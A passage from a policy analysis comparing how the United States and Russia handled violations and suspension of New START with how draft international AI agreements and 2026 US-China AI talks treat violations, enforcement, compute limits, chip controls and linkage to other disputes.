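| Inspections | Refused from August 2022 | Stopped preparing to receive them in June 2023 |
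| Database every six months | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in March 2023, but published its totals in May |
| Daily notifications | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |
| Telemetry | Stopped in February 2023 | Stopped in June 2023 |

The Arms Control Association reported that Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, called his country's decision to keep the limits "nothing more than a gesture of goodwill". The two governments disagreed about whether the treaty required Russia to keep the limits or Russia was doing so voluntarily, but the limits were the same in both cases.

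Some critics wanted a stronger response. Moore argued in January 2023 that blocking inspections and commission meetings defeated the purpose of the treaty, according to The Washington Times (2023). If he was right, Russia had committed a material breach and the United States could have suspended the whole treaty, including its limits. Suspending the limits would have freed Russia from them too, at a time when American inspectors could not see what it was doing.

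### Who lost sight of whom

Acton warned in 2014 that if the United States retaliated through New START, it would lose more information than Russia would. By 2023 Russia had already stopped providing that information, so the United States did not lose any more by withholding its own data.

With the Russian suspension, the United States did lose an important way to check how many warheads Russia's missiles carried. Satellites can be used to count missile silos and submarines, but not the warheads inside a missile. Inspectors could count those by choosing a missile and having the Russians open its nose. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 deployed warheads, one below the limit of 1,550. It could have broken the limit by adding a few warheads to missiles already in their silos.

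In its later reports to Congress, the State Department thought that Russia had not gone far beyond the limit, but could not rule out that Russia had at times exceeded it by a small number. So the United States could probably still have noticed a large build-up, but it could no longer tell whether Russia was complying exactly, which was the purpose of the inspections.

Russia lost less from the American countermeasures because the United States publishes its defence budgets and debates its weapons in Congress. In May 2023 it also released totals of 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and bombers. The U.S. State Department (2023) said it did this for the sake of strategic stability, and described the totals as a small portion of what it had withheld. Russia did lose the details for each base and the daily reports of movements, and it never resumed its own reports to get them back, but nobody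 outside the Russian government knows how much it missed them.

An American official could still defend the countermeasures on the grounds that continuing to send everything would have given Russia all the benefits of the exchange without it giving anything in return, and might have led Congress to object to the treaty itself. But the notifications had also served American interests by showing Russian planners that no attack was coming. The US government seems to have recognised this, because it kept sending notices of missile launches and major nuclear exercises, the events Russia could most dangerously mistake for an attack.

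New START's limits lasted for almost six years without inspections, and for the last three without data exchanges. They lasted even though the treaty depended on checking, because neither country wanted a quick build-up and both could count launchers from space. SALT II had survived without ratification for similar reasons.

### The argument over compartmentalisation

The United States now wanted to discuss nuclear weapons in spite of the war. On the day of Putin's announcement, Secretary of State Antony Blinken said the United States was ready to talk "irrespective of anything else going on in the world or in our relationship", as the Arms Control Association's *World Faults Russia's New START Suspension* reported. On 2 June 2023, the day after the second round of countermeasures, Sullivan made the offer described at the start, to talk without preconditions about managing nuclear risks and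 replacing New START.

Moscow said at first that it would consider the offer, and Washington followed up with a written proposal. Lavrov publicly rejected the proposal in January 2024, saying that Russia could not discuss strategic stability separately while the West was supporting a war against it. He did not rule out future talks, but said Washington would have to change its policy first.

Washington's earlier refusal to hold talks weakened its case. American and Russian working groups met in December 2021 and January 2022 to discuss arms control, and the talks showed modest promise. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the United States refused to resume them, although Russia said it was ready to continue. Sokov notes that by 2023 the positions had reversed, with Washington asking for talks and Moscow refusing. Each government had refused talks as a way to punish the other.

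Sokov doubts that governments can insulate arms control from a crisis unless both decide to. The usual counterexample is the SALT talks, which continued during the Vietnam War, but Sokov argues that Nixon limited the war's effect on relations with Moscow as a whole rather than isolating arms control from it. This is a fair reading of Kissinger's linkage, which treated every issue as part of one relationship. Sokov also thinks Cold War leaders expected their rivalry to last for decades and so wanted to make it safer. In the war over Ukraine, he writes, both Russia and the West have believed they could win soon, which gives them less reason to stabilise the conflict.

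Even so, Russia insulated some commitments. Throughout its war in Ukraine, it kept to the limits and went on announcing missile launches, neither of which required it to admit foreign inspectors or hold meetings. It cut off inspections and talks, which the United States seemed to value more than Russia did. Russia used linkage where it had little to lose by refusing, but kept commitments insulated where it wanted protection from an American build-up.

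After nuclear talks with the United States in November 2023, China similarly declined to hold another round because of American arms transfers to Taiwan (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

### The treaty expires

In September 2025 Putin offered to keep New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. He did not ask for any change in American policy on Ukraine. He also did not offer to resume inspections, so the United States would have had to keep relying on its satellites to monitor Russian forces.

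Trump never formally accepted the offer. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in more than half a century no agreement capped the two largest nuclear arsenals. His administration gave several reasons for letting it expire. Trump called it a "bad deal" that Russia was "grossly violating", and Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms-control official, said that a treaty with only one nuclear power was no longer appropriate. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reported that DiNanno mentioned China's build-up and Russia's short-range nuclear weapons.

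The blocked inspections counted against New START in the end, though China probably counted for more. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that true arms control had become impossible without China. This condition differed from the ones Nixon and Carter faced because it required a third country to accept limits, which Russia could not deliver, rather than asking Russia to behave better elsewhere. Russia replied that Britain and France should then be included.

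American and Russian officials discussed the treaty that week in Abu Dhabi, where they were meeting about Ukraine. Axios reported that they had considered an informal arrangement to observe its limits for at least six months. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said an informal extension was "hard to imagine", but that both sides saw the need to start talks soon (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). The two governments did agree to restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in 2021.

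The arms talks did not follow. In August, after six months without limits, the Russian newspaper Kommersant quoted a source who said that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject and that Moscow saw no point in making further proposals (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In late September Peskov said that talks should have started "yesterday", because an agreement would need long and detailed work by experts (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

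On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first such meeting of the three countries' leaders. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The full text, published in Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), contains no limits, inspections or dates. Putin conceded afterwards that the declaration set no ambitious goals.

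The obstacle to actual limits is the difference in size between the three countries' arsenals. China has more than 600 warheads, and the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000, according to the Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said the Chinese had asked whether he would give up 2,000 weapons if they stopped building, and that doing so would be hard for him. But Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it negotiates.

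The declaration does not mention Ukraine, where the war was still going on. On paper, the three governments agreed to discuss nuclear risks separately from the war, much as Sullivan had proposed to Russia in 2023. But Sullivan had wanted to talk while the United States armed Ukraine and tightened sanctions, and Russia had refused. By the time Putin agreed in Shenzhen, Trump was calling him a friend and had rejected new sanctions on Russia.

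## 2023 to 2026: what draft AI agreements say about violations

No treaty limits the compute used to train AI, and the most detailed draft agreements so far were written by researchers. Most of the research behind them concerns detecting violations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for governments to find AI chips, check that nobody is using known chips for a large training run, and confirm that a developer has submitted the right model for testing, but it leaves out enforcement. Iklé had complained about the same gap in the debate over a nuclear test ban.

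Beginning with detection made sense because most of the methods in the survey still needed years of development. But how good detection has to be depends partly on the response chosen. A government can ask a question privately on weak evidence, but it needs to be nearly certain if it might order an air strike.

The fullest draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), allows for air strikes. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that thinks advanced AI could well cause human extinction. Published in November 2025, it has fifteen articles with a commentary on each. It is separate from an earlier draft treaty on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by MIRI's founder and its president.

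### What counts as a violation

The United States and China would lead the agreement, and other countries could join. It would stop everyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all intellectual tasks, until researchers knew how to do so safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP | No report or approval needed |
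| From 10<sup>22</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | The developer's government reports the run in advance, with its code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve it |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | Prohibited |

Owners would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s can do about 1.6 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second. At 40 per cent of that speed, they would need about five years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10<sup>22</sup>. The owner of a small cluster could therefore evade the reporting rule fairly easily, but could hardly carry out a prohibited run.

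The upper limit is about a quarter of the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another like it. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by about two-thirds each year. For the same reason, the head of the agreement's technical body could lower the limit immediately in an urgent case, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. A training run that was legal when a developer planned it could therefore become a violation before it finished.

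Definitions matter too, as they did when Soviet negotiators refused to define a "heavy" missile. In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, Miotti (2023) also proposed a ban above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers. Developers now mostly train with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a government could argue that a huge training run contained hardly any FLOP. The MIRI draft closes this loophole by counting operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total.

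A more serious problem is that the draft does not distinguish minor violations from major ones. Under Article II, the parties would assume that any unauthorised development above the limits was an attempt to build superintelligence. The accuser would then not have to prove what a secret project was for, which is often impossible. But a university that exceeded the limit by 10 per cent would fall into the same category as a government with a hidden data centre. Nelson's proposal after the INF Treaty, to agree in advance on how serious different violations are, would help.

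### Five days to answer

A party with a concern would first raise it with the country it suspects, and inform the technical body and the Executive Council, which would initially consist of the United States and China. Article XI would give the accused country 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, allows ten days. They think even five days may be too long. The 10,000-chip data centre in the earlier example could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in about three days.

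If the explanation was unsatisfactory, the accuser could ask the council for a challenge inspection. If the council called for one, the accused country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials could watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

If the council found a violation, it could subject the violator to closer monitoring or tighter limits, make it give up chips, call for sanctions, or recommend that the parties use force. Closer monitoring and tighter limits stay within the agreement and would let the agreement continue, so a defender of insulation could accept them, whereas sanctions are outward linkage.

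Unlike the naval treaties of the 1930s, the MIRI draft has no escalator clause that would let a party exceed the limit after another party had done so. Scher and colleagues think superintelligence would threaten everyone regardless of who built it, so a second forbidden training run would only add to the danger. This is the main reason their draft depends so much on penalties outside the agreement. A government that saw AI mainly as a weapon would want the right to catch up. The law of treaties would give it grounds to suspend the agreement after a material breach, unless the negotiators had excluded that option.

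### Can the accused block a finding?

Article III requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions of the Executive Council, with no exception for an accused member. Article X explicitly requires consensus for a challenge inspection. The United States and China could therefore each veto an inspection of a site on their own territory.

The text does not define a "proactive" decision, so it is less clear whether an accused member could also veto a finding that it had broken the agreement. MIRI's *Summary*, an informal guide from May 2026, describes the council as acting by "unanimous consensus", which suggests an accused member could. Russia had the same power in the INF Treaty's commission.

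The veto over inspections is surprising, because Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under that convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of a much larger council vote against it within 12 hours, and neither the accuser nor the accused can vote. In a council of two, that voting ban would leave nobody to vote when one member accused the other. But negotiators could still copy the convention's default and let an inspection go ahead unless both members voted to stop it. The UN Security Council's snapback procedure for Iran reversed the usual voting rule in a similar way. The limit of 20 inspections a year would discourage frivolous requests.

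Each country could also veto the other's permitted training. A run between the two thresholds could not begin until inspectors from both countries had approved it in writing, and Article IV does not require an inspector to give a reason for refusing. This is a strong safeguard against disguised violations, but it would also make inward linkage very easy. Washington could hold up every Chinese run in this range during a dispute over Taiwan without breaking the agreement.

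### Permission to use force

Under Article XII, a party could act alone, without waiting for the council, if it had "credible evidence" that any state or group was trying to build superintelligence in breach of the agreement's rules. The party would normally begin with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, or there was no time for them, it could take "Protective Actions", which include sabotaging the project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips and bombing its data centre.

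The attack would have to be necessary and proportionate. The attacker would have to announce publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop. It could not use the attack to seize territory or overthrow a government. The other parties would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards, but an attacker that was a member of the council might be able to block any criticism.

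The combination of Articles X and XII is a mistake, because it would let China veto an inspection of its data centre but not an attack on it. If China vetoed the inspection, the United States would have to choose between sanctions and force with worse evidence than the inspection would have provided. In Dunworth's "ladder", by contrast, the mildest steps are the easiest to take.

Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998, the Stuxnet computer virus that destroyed Iranian centrifuges, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in 2025. They say that precedents in general show only that governments can do something, not that it will work. These precedents are discouraging about whether it will work, because Iraq and Iran both stopped cooperating with inspectors after they were bombed. Unlike the United States and China, neither country had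 nuclear weapons to respond with.

### Leaving the agreement

The MIRI draft uses the familiar withdrawal clause about "extraordinary events" and "supreme interests", but sets much stricter conditions for leaving. A country would have to give 12 months' notice. During that year, it would have to hand over or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips, under international supervision. After leaving, it could still be attacked if it tried to build superintelligence.

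These conditions are meant to prevent a repeat of what happened with North Korea, which left the NPT and then built a bomb with the plants it already had. They would probably work on a country that had few chips and feared the others. It is hard to imagine the United States or China obeying them, because a government that wanted to leave to train larger models would have to give up the means to train them. It would be more likely to leave without notice, or to stay and cheat.

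Finke recommends a notice period of only four months because he has a different situation in mind. A country outside the agreement, previously far behind, buys enough chips to match the leading members and starts to build a data centre for them. The members need to be free of their limits before the data centre is finished, and the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. About 72 per cent of the 86 international agreements in a study he cites have longer notice periods.

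The one-year wait before withdrawal in the MIRI draft gives the other parties time to disarm the departing country, while Finke's four-month wait lets a member leave soon enough to protect itself. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of catching up. A state could still leave under Article 62 of the Vienna Convention after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances, and Finke thinks the sudden rise of an outside competitor might qualify.

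He also proposes that the agreement end after five years unless the parties agree on conditions for relaxing its limits or extend it by two years. A fixed term gives an unhappy member a reason to wait instead of cheating or leaving. It also lets companies prepare for the end of the limits, for instance by stockpiling chips.

### Drafts that leave the penalty open

Other drafts cover violations in less detail. Miotti's draft treaty would have countries settle disputes by negotiation and report anyone suspected of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China could each veto a response. Each country would have to prepare and test a plan for halting a dangerous training run on its own territory, which would help against a reckless company but not against a government that supported the run. The treaty would also require negotiations on an enforcement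 agency and let members leave on six months' notice. It contains no penalties for states that violate it.

Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, proposed a conditional treaty. Public AI safety institutes, such as the one in Britain, would test every model above a compute threshold during its training. If they found an unacceptable risk, the country concerned would have to pause the work. Countries would bear "ultimate responsibility" for enforcing this, but the recommendations do not cover what would happen if a country refused.

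A refusal could also be sincere. Inspectors can, at least in principle, check whether a run exceeded 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, but "unacceptable risk" is a matter of judgement. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that current tests cannot show that a model is safe. An American institute might find a Chinese model too dangerous while Chinese experts honestly disagreed. The flexible standard lets low-risk projects continue where a fixed limit would stop them, but it makes violations harder to establish and therefore to punish.

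Scholefield and colleagues do see a role for trade. They cite research finding that treaties have worked better when they dealt with trade or finance and had a means of enforcement. They also describe a proposal by Robert Trager and others in which countries that met international safety standards would restrict trade in AI products with those that did not. This is a narrow form of outward linkage, because the penalty falls on the industry that the standards are meant to regulate.

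Daley's August 2026 proposal for declared and monitored training runs is more specific about violations than these two and much milder than the MIRI draft. The table shows where each proposal falls between insulation and linkage.

| Proposal | What follows a violation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Negotiation, or a report to the Security Council | Insulation, mainly because it contains no penalties |
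| Scholefield and colleagues | Each country enforces the rules at home | Insulation, with trade as a possible incentive |
| Finke | Damage to the violator's reputation, perhaps sanctions | Weak outward linkage |
| Daley | Consequences agreed in advance, such as extra inspections or lost market access | Begins with insulation and moves to outward linkage |
| Scher and colleagues | Monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force | Strong outward linkage |

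Most of the drafts that insulate an agreement from disputes over violations do not argue for doing so. Sullivan and Acton had reasons for protecting a treaty from a dispute, whereas Miotti and Scholefield et al. left governments to decide how to respond. A government that discovered a violation would then be in the position of the United States after 2014, when it spent years working out what to do about Russia's 9M729 missile.

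### Chips that need another country's permission

Hardware could provide a faster penalty than sanctions. Finke describes an arrangement in which the parties hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them can halt development by withholding its key. One way to do this would be to build each chip so that it works only while it has a valid digital licence. If each licence lasted a month and needed signatures from both Washington and Beijing, either could stop the other's chips within a month by refusing to sign. Chips in a hidden data centre would stop too, because the shutdown would not depend on anyone sending them a signal.

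Scher and colleagues mention licences of this kind in their commentary on withdrawal, but not in the draft agreement's articles. They also mention kill switches that would let American and Chinese officials permanently shut off each other's clusters, and placing important data centres in third countries that could seize them.

Withholding licences in response to a violation takes away exactly what the violator misused, and the injured party can restore them as soon as the violator complies. The injured party could also limit the penalty to one suspicious cluster. A permanent kill switch has none of this flexibility, and a government that used one after a false alarm could not undo the damage.

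The political difficulty is that chips running AI models for banks and hospitals would depend on a rival's signature, which the rival could withhold for any reason. Russia used New START inspections as leverage against the United States over Ukraine, and shared keys would be much stronger leverage. An agreement would need a rule about who may withhold a signature and on what evidence. If both countries had to agree first, the accused country could again veto the penalty. If one could act alone, it could shut down the other's AI industry during an unrelated crisis.

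The locks would also have to withstand attack by the government that owns the chips. Scher and Thiergart warned that anyone who extracts the secret key from a chip that reports its location can make it report a false location, and a licence system would have a similar weakness. They thought researchers could design and test one kind of tamper-resistant processor in under two years and attach it to existing chips. But they did not think existing chips were secure enough to resist a well-resourced state.

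A less intrusive idea is to build chips that can run a finished model but are of little use for training a new one. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange updates to the model, whereas a small group of chips can answer users' questions with little contact with other chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside, which could carry text but not the updates needed for training. Chips designed only for inference (running a finished model) would build a similar restriction into the hardware, and Scher and Thiergart list them among the technologies that need an early start.

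Inference-only chips would slow a violation without punishing anyone, because a country that owned mostly such chips would first have to obtain other chips. The remaining parties would then have time for questions and inspections before they had to consider sanctions, so insulation would be less risky. Neither country would gain the power to turn off the other's economy. But developers increasingly improve models by having them attempt many problems and training them on the results, and most of that work is inference, which these chips could still do. The chips also would not prevent the use of a dangerous model that already exists.

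### Would authorised force keep countries out, or start a war?

A country that signed the MIRI draft would accept in advance that others might bomb its data centres, and would promise not to retaliate. Smaller countries would have a particular reason to hesitate, because the United States and China would judge whether an attack on a smaller country had been justified. Iklé described democracies that hesitated even to rearm after a violation, and such governments would find it hard to ratify this clause.

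Scher and colleagues reply that many agreements already rest on an unspoken threat of force. They wrote theirs down because they think clear consequences deter better, and because written conditions may prevent abuse. MIRI adds that governments which understood the danger might attack a rival's project even without an agreement, and that the agreement gives them alternatives, such as verification and a procedure for disputes. Staying out would not protect a country, because Article XII also applies to non-members. Non-members would also lose access to AI chips.

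These replies are reasonable for a small country deciding whether to join an agreement that the great powers already support. They are weaker for the great powers, because the agreement cannot exist without them. China would be unlikely to accept an American missile strike as permitted enforcement just because it had signed a promise to do so. The promise not to retaliate would matter most in a war scare, when leaders would be least inclined to keep it. A shorter Article XII, limited to sanctions and the loss of chips, would deter less but might be easier to ratify. Governments would keep the right of self-defence even if the text did not mention force.

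### Would China cheat?

Sceptics such as Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on an AI agreement. A violation could benefit China quickly. Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so China would catch up in about seven months if the United States stopped and China continued at its previous pace. China also has no free press or opposition parties to expose a secret programme, and Perkovich thinks cheating is less risky without them.

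Scher and colleagues expect each government to suspect the other of hiding chips, and they name secret state projects as one of the main threats to the agreement. They therefore propose locating existing chips as well as new ones, interviewing researchers, offering asylum to whistleblowers and letting both countries' intelligence agencies check independently. They add that a race to superintelligence would be disastrous for the winner too, so a government that understood this would gain nothing by cheating.

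The last argument depends on what Chinese leaders believe, and it applies only to superintelligence. A government that feared superintelligence would still have a motive to cheat if it expected a training run at ten times the legal limit to be safe and to produce a useful military system. The other measures are more convincing, but China could veto the challenge inspection, which is the best way to settle a suspicion about a particular site. Anyone who takes the sceptics seriously should want to remove that veto before adding heavier penalties.

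The sceptics' prediction is also not enough to rule out an agreement. The Soviet Union cheated on the ABM Treaty, but the United States still gained by staying in it because the violation was slow and visible. The danger from cheating on an AI agreement depends on how much China could gain before others noticed and reacted. An agreement could tolerate some risk of cheating if a hidden training run would be small and slow, but even a low probability might be too much if a single undetected run could give China a decisive advantage. In that case, the United States would have to rely on its lead. Scher and Thiergart think export controls on chips and strong protection of US models might preserve that lead, at least for a while.

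### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), propose an approach that does not require a treaty. They expect that if one country seemed about to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals would sabotage its projects, and that each country would hold back because it knew this. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rival might begin with spying and covert interference in a training run, go on to open cyberattacks and finally attack data centres or their power supplies. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

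This kind of deterrence is attractive because it requires no agreement that countries would have to ratify and could then violate. It also doesn't require trust in inspectors, and the threat doesn't depend on a council's vote. If American and Chinese leaders already fear each other's AI projects, some deterrence of this kind may exist regardless of what they sign.

But nuclear deterrence concerns an attack that everyone would notice. Here each government would have to decide, using only its own intelligence, when a rival's ordinary progress had become a bid for dominance. It might act too late, or attack a project that was never a threat. Sabotage may also achieve little if the developer has copies of the model elsewhere. Fear of sabotage also gives governments a reason to hide and fortify their data centres, which makes misjudgements more likely.

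Article XII of the MIRI draft contains nearly the same threat, but the draft also sets a numerical limit, requires sites to be declared and provides for a five-day exchange of questions before force is used. These measures do not make force safe, but they give a government more chances to find out that its suspicions are wrong. The sabotage approach also lacks an agreement that could be insulated from other disputes, so a quarrel over Taiwan could affect how each side interprets the other's next training run.

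## 2026: what the United States and China have tied to their AI talks

No agreement limits frontier AI today, so neither the United States nor China can break one. But either could cut off their AI talks over an unrelated dispute, which would be inward linkage.

The talks have already stalled once. Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to hold a dialogue on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024, according to Fudan University. There was no second round under Biden. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to hold intergovernmental talks on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.

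### What the two governments agreed in September

During Xi's visit to Washington in late September, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. They did not agree to limits on training runs or chips, or to any verification. The table compares the American fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), with Chinese statements in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

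| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | AI dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Setting | Not mentioned | The economic and trade consultations, led by Bessent and He Lifeng |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | Before the end of November |
| Incidents | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for AI-related incidents |

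Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Using two names is harmless as long as both mean AI in general, but under a binding agreement a government could argue that an ordinary AI system was not "super" enough for the rules to apply.

The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue in the long run. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the dialogue an important pathway for global AI governance and wanted the United Nations to have a central role (Yeni Şafak, *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*).

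### Talks inside the trade negotiations

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who lead their countries' trade negotiations, held the first AI session during the eighth round, which ran from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry then listed the AI dialogue among ten results of the round, according to Global Times' *China announces 10 outcomes from latest trade talks with US*. The others included lower tariffs on about $30 billion of goods from each country and an extension of their trade truce to 10 January 2027. The White House put the dialogue in the same fact sheet as Chinese purchases of American coal and shipments of rare earths, metals that many electronics manufacturers need.

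This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He already meet regularly, and both presidents care about the results. Each government also wants something from the other, so success on tariffs might make cooperation on AI easier, as Kissinger had hoped with arms control.

But if the trade negotiations break down, the AI dialogue will lose its leaders and its usual occasion for meeting. Officials who need a tariff deal might also be tempted to concede something on AI to get it. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) had recommended a narrower approach in July: a modest exchange of technical practices, with technical experts in both delegations and export controls not up for negotiation.

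### The meeting in Shenzhen

Bessent described his plans for the dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November, reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and said the channel would let them alert each other directly to serious incidents. He said Trump's coming meeting with Xi in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, but that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

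Six days later the US Commerce Department made it harder for Chinese companies to use advanced American chips in data centres outside China, where they can rent computing power. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi nevertheless welcomed Trump at the airport on 18 November and met him for about an hour the next day. Xi asked for closer coordination on AI safety and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

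The American account was more specific. On 20 November Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither country should begin a major military operation without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump announced the same day that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI but gave no details, KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported. Unless the two governments publish an agreed text, China could later deny promising as much as Bessent described.

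Neither Global Times nor The Straits Times reported a separate session of the AI dialogue in Shenzhen. The presidents therefore seem to have discussed AI without the promised November round taking place, though officials still had until the end of the month to hold it.

The new chip rule did not stop the meeting, so China kept the two subjects apart, at least for that week. It may have done so because it needs Trump's help. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks Beijing wants Trump to restrain the officials in his government who favour more export controls. China can also retaliate later. Its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States was due to expire later in November, and the trade truce ends in January.

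### When China has suspended talks over Taiwan

China has cut off talks with the United States over Taiwan twice in recent years. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited the island in August 2022, China cancelled talks between military commanders, annual talks between the defence ministries and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, illegal drugs and three other subjects. Safety at sea was unrelated to Pelosi's visit, but China apparently thought that the United States wanted these contacts more than China did.

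The military contacts were still suspended in February 2023, when an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the United States. The American defence secretary tried to telephone his Chinese counterpart, who refused the call. China agreed to restore the contacts only in November 2023, when Biden and Xi met in California.

In the second case, China announced on 17 July 2024 that it had suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. The talks had begun only the previous November and had produced no limits, so China gave up very little. Despite the dispute, Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China seems to have treated this statement of principle, which required no inspections or further meetings, differently from regular talks about its arsenal.

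Taiwan could interrupt the AI dialogue in the same way. Xi warned Trump in Shenzhen to handle the issue properly and avoid "major disruptions", according to Global Times. The Heritage Foundation (2026) argued in September that Trump should base arms sales to Taiwan on its security needs and American law, and not use them as leverage in any negotiation with Beijing. If Trump followed this advice, he could not offer to delay an arms sale to save the AI talks.

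An AI dialogue led by the economic officials Bessent and He may be safer from a quarrel over Taiwan than one led by generals or arms-control officials. The talks China suspended in 2022 did not include trade or financial ones, and economic officials from the two countries kept meeting after July 2024. But such a dialogue is more exposed to a quarrel over tariffs or chips.

In September the two governments also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Thượng đỉnh Mỹ*. If China suspends military contacts again, whether it keeps the AI channel open will show how separate the two channels are.

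### Chips as a penalty or a bargaining chip

The United States can use its export controls on advanced AI chips for linkage. Officials and researchers want to use these controls in different ways that are hard to combine.

One purpose of the controls is to preserve the American lead in AI. Bessent said on 20 November that this lead was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Controls with this purpose would stay in place whatever China did about AI safety. They may slow Chinese developers, but they give Beijing no reason to accept limits on AI. Similarly, the oil embargo gave Iraq little reason to disarm once American leaders had said it would stay in place.

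Another purpose of export controls is to get something in return for relaxing them. In July 2025 Bessent called the restrictions on the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, a "negotiating chip" that Washington had used in trade talks. The United States had just decided to allow H20 sales again, after China agreed to ship more rare earths. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended such sales at the time by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. According to KJZZ, Lutnick still favoured selling chips to China in November 2026, while Bessent had become more hawkish.

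Cutting off chip sales could also serve as a penalty in a future AI agreement, as part of the loss of market access that Daley proposes. Washington cannot cut off chips that it already refuses to sell, so this threat would deter cheating only if China had access to the chips and expected to keep it as long as it complied. If Washington trades that access for rare earths, it may find it hard to withdraw it later without upsetting the trade deal.

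Lutnick's policy would therefore strengthen a future penalty, because a country that depends on American chips has more to lose. But China could use the chips in the meantime to train better models, and might violate an agreement only after it had caught up. The stricter policy avoids this risk but leaves the United States with less to withhold.

The threat may also be weaker than it looks. The best American chip that China may buy with a licence is Nvidia's H200, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to develop their own. Trump said he would be content to sell China no chips, but acknowledged that the Chinese would then make their own. Beijing's anger over the November rule suggests that it cares more about renting better chips abroad, so cutting off that access might be a more effective penalty. China could respond by restricting mineral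 exports, so the United States would have to accept some harm to itself.

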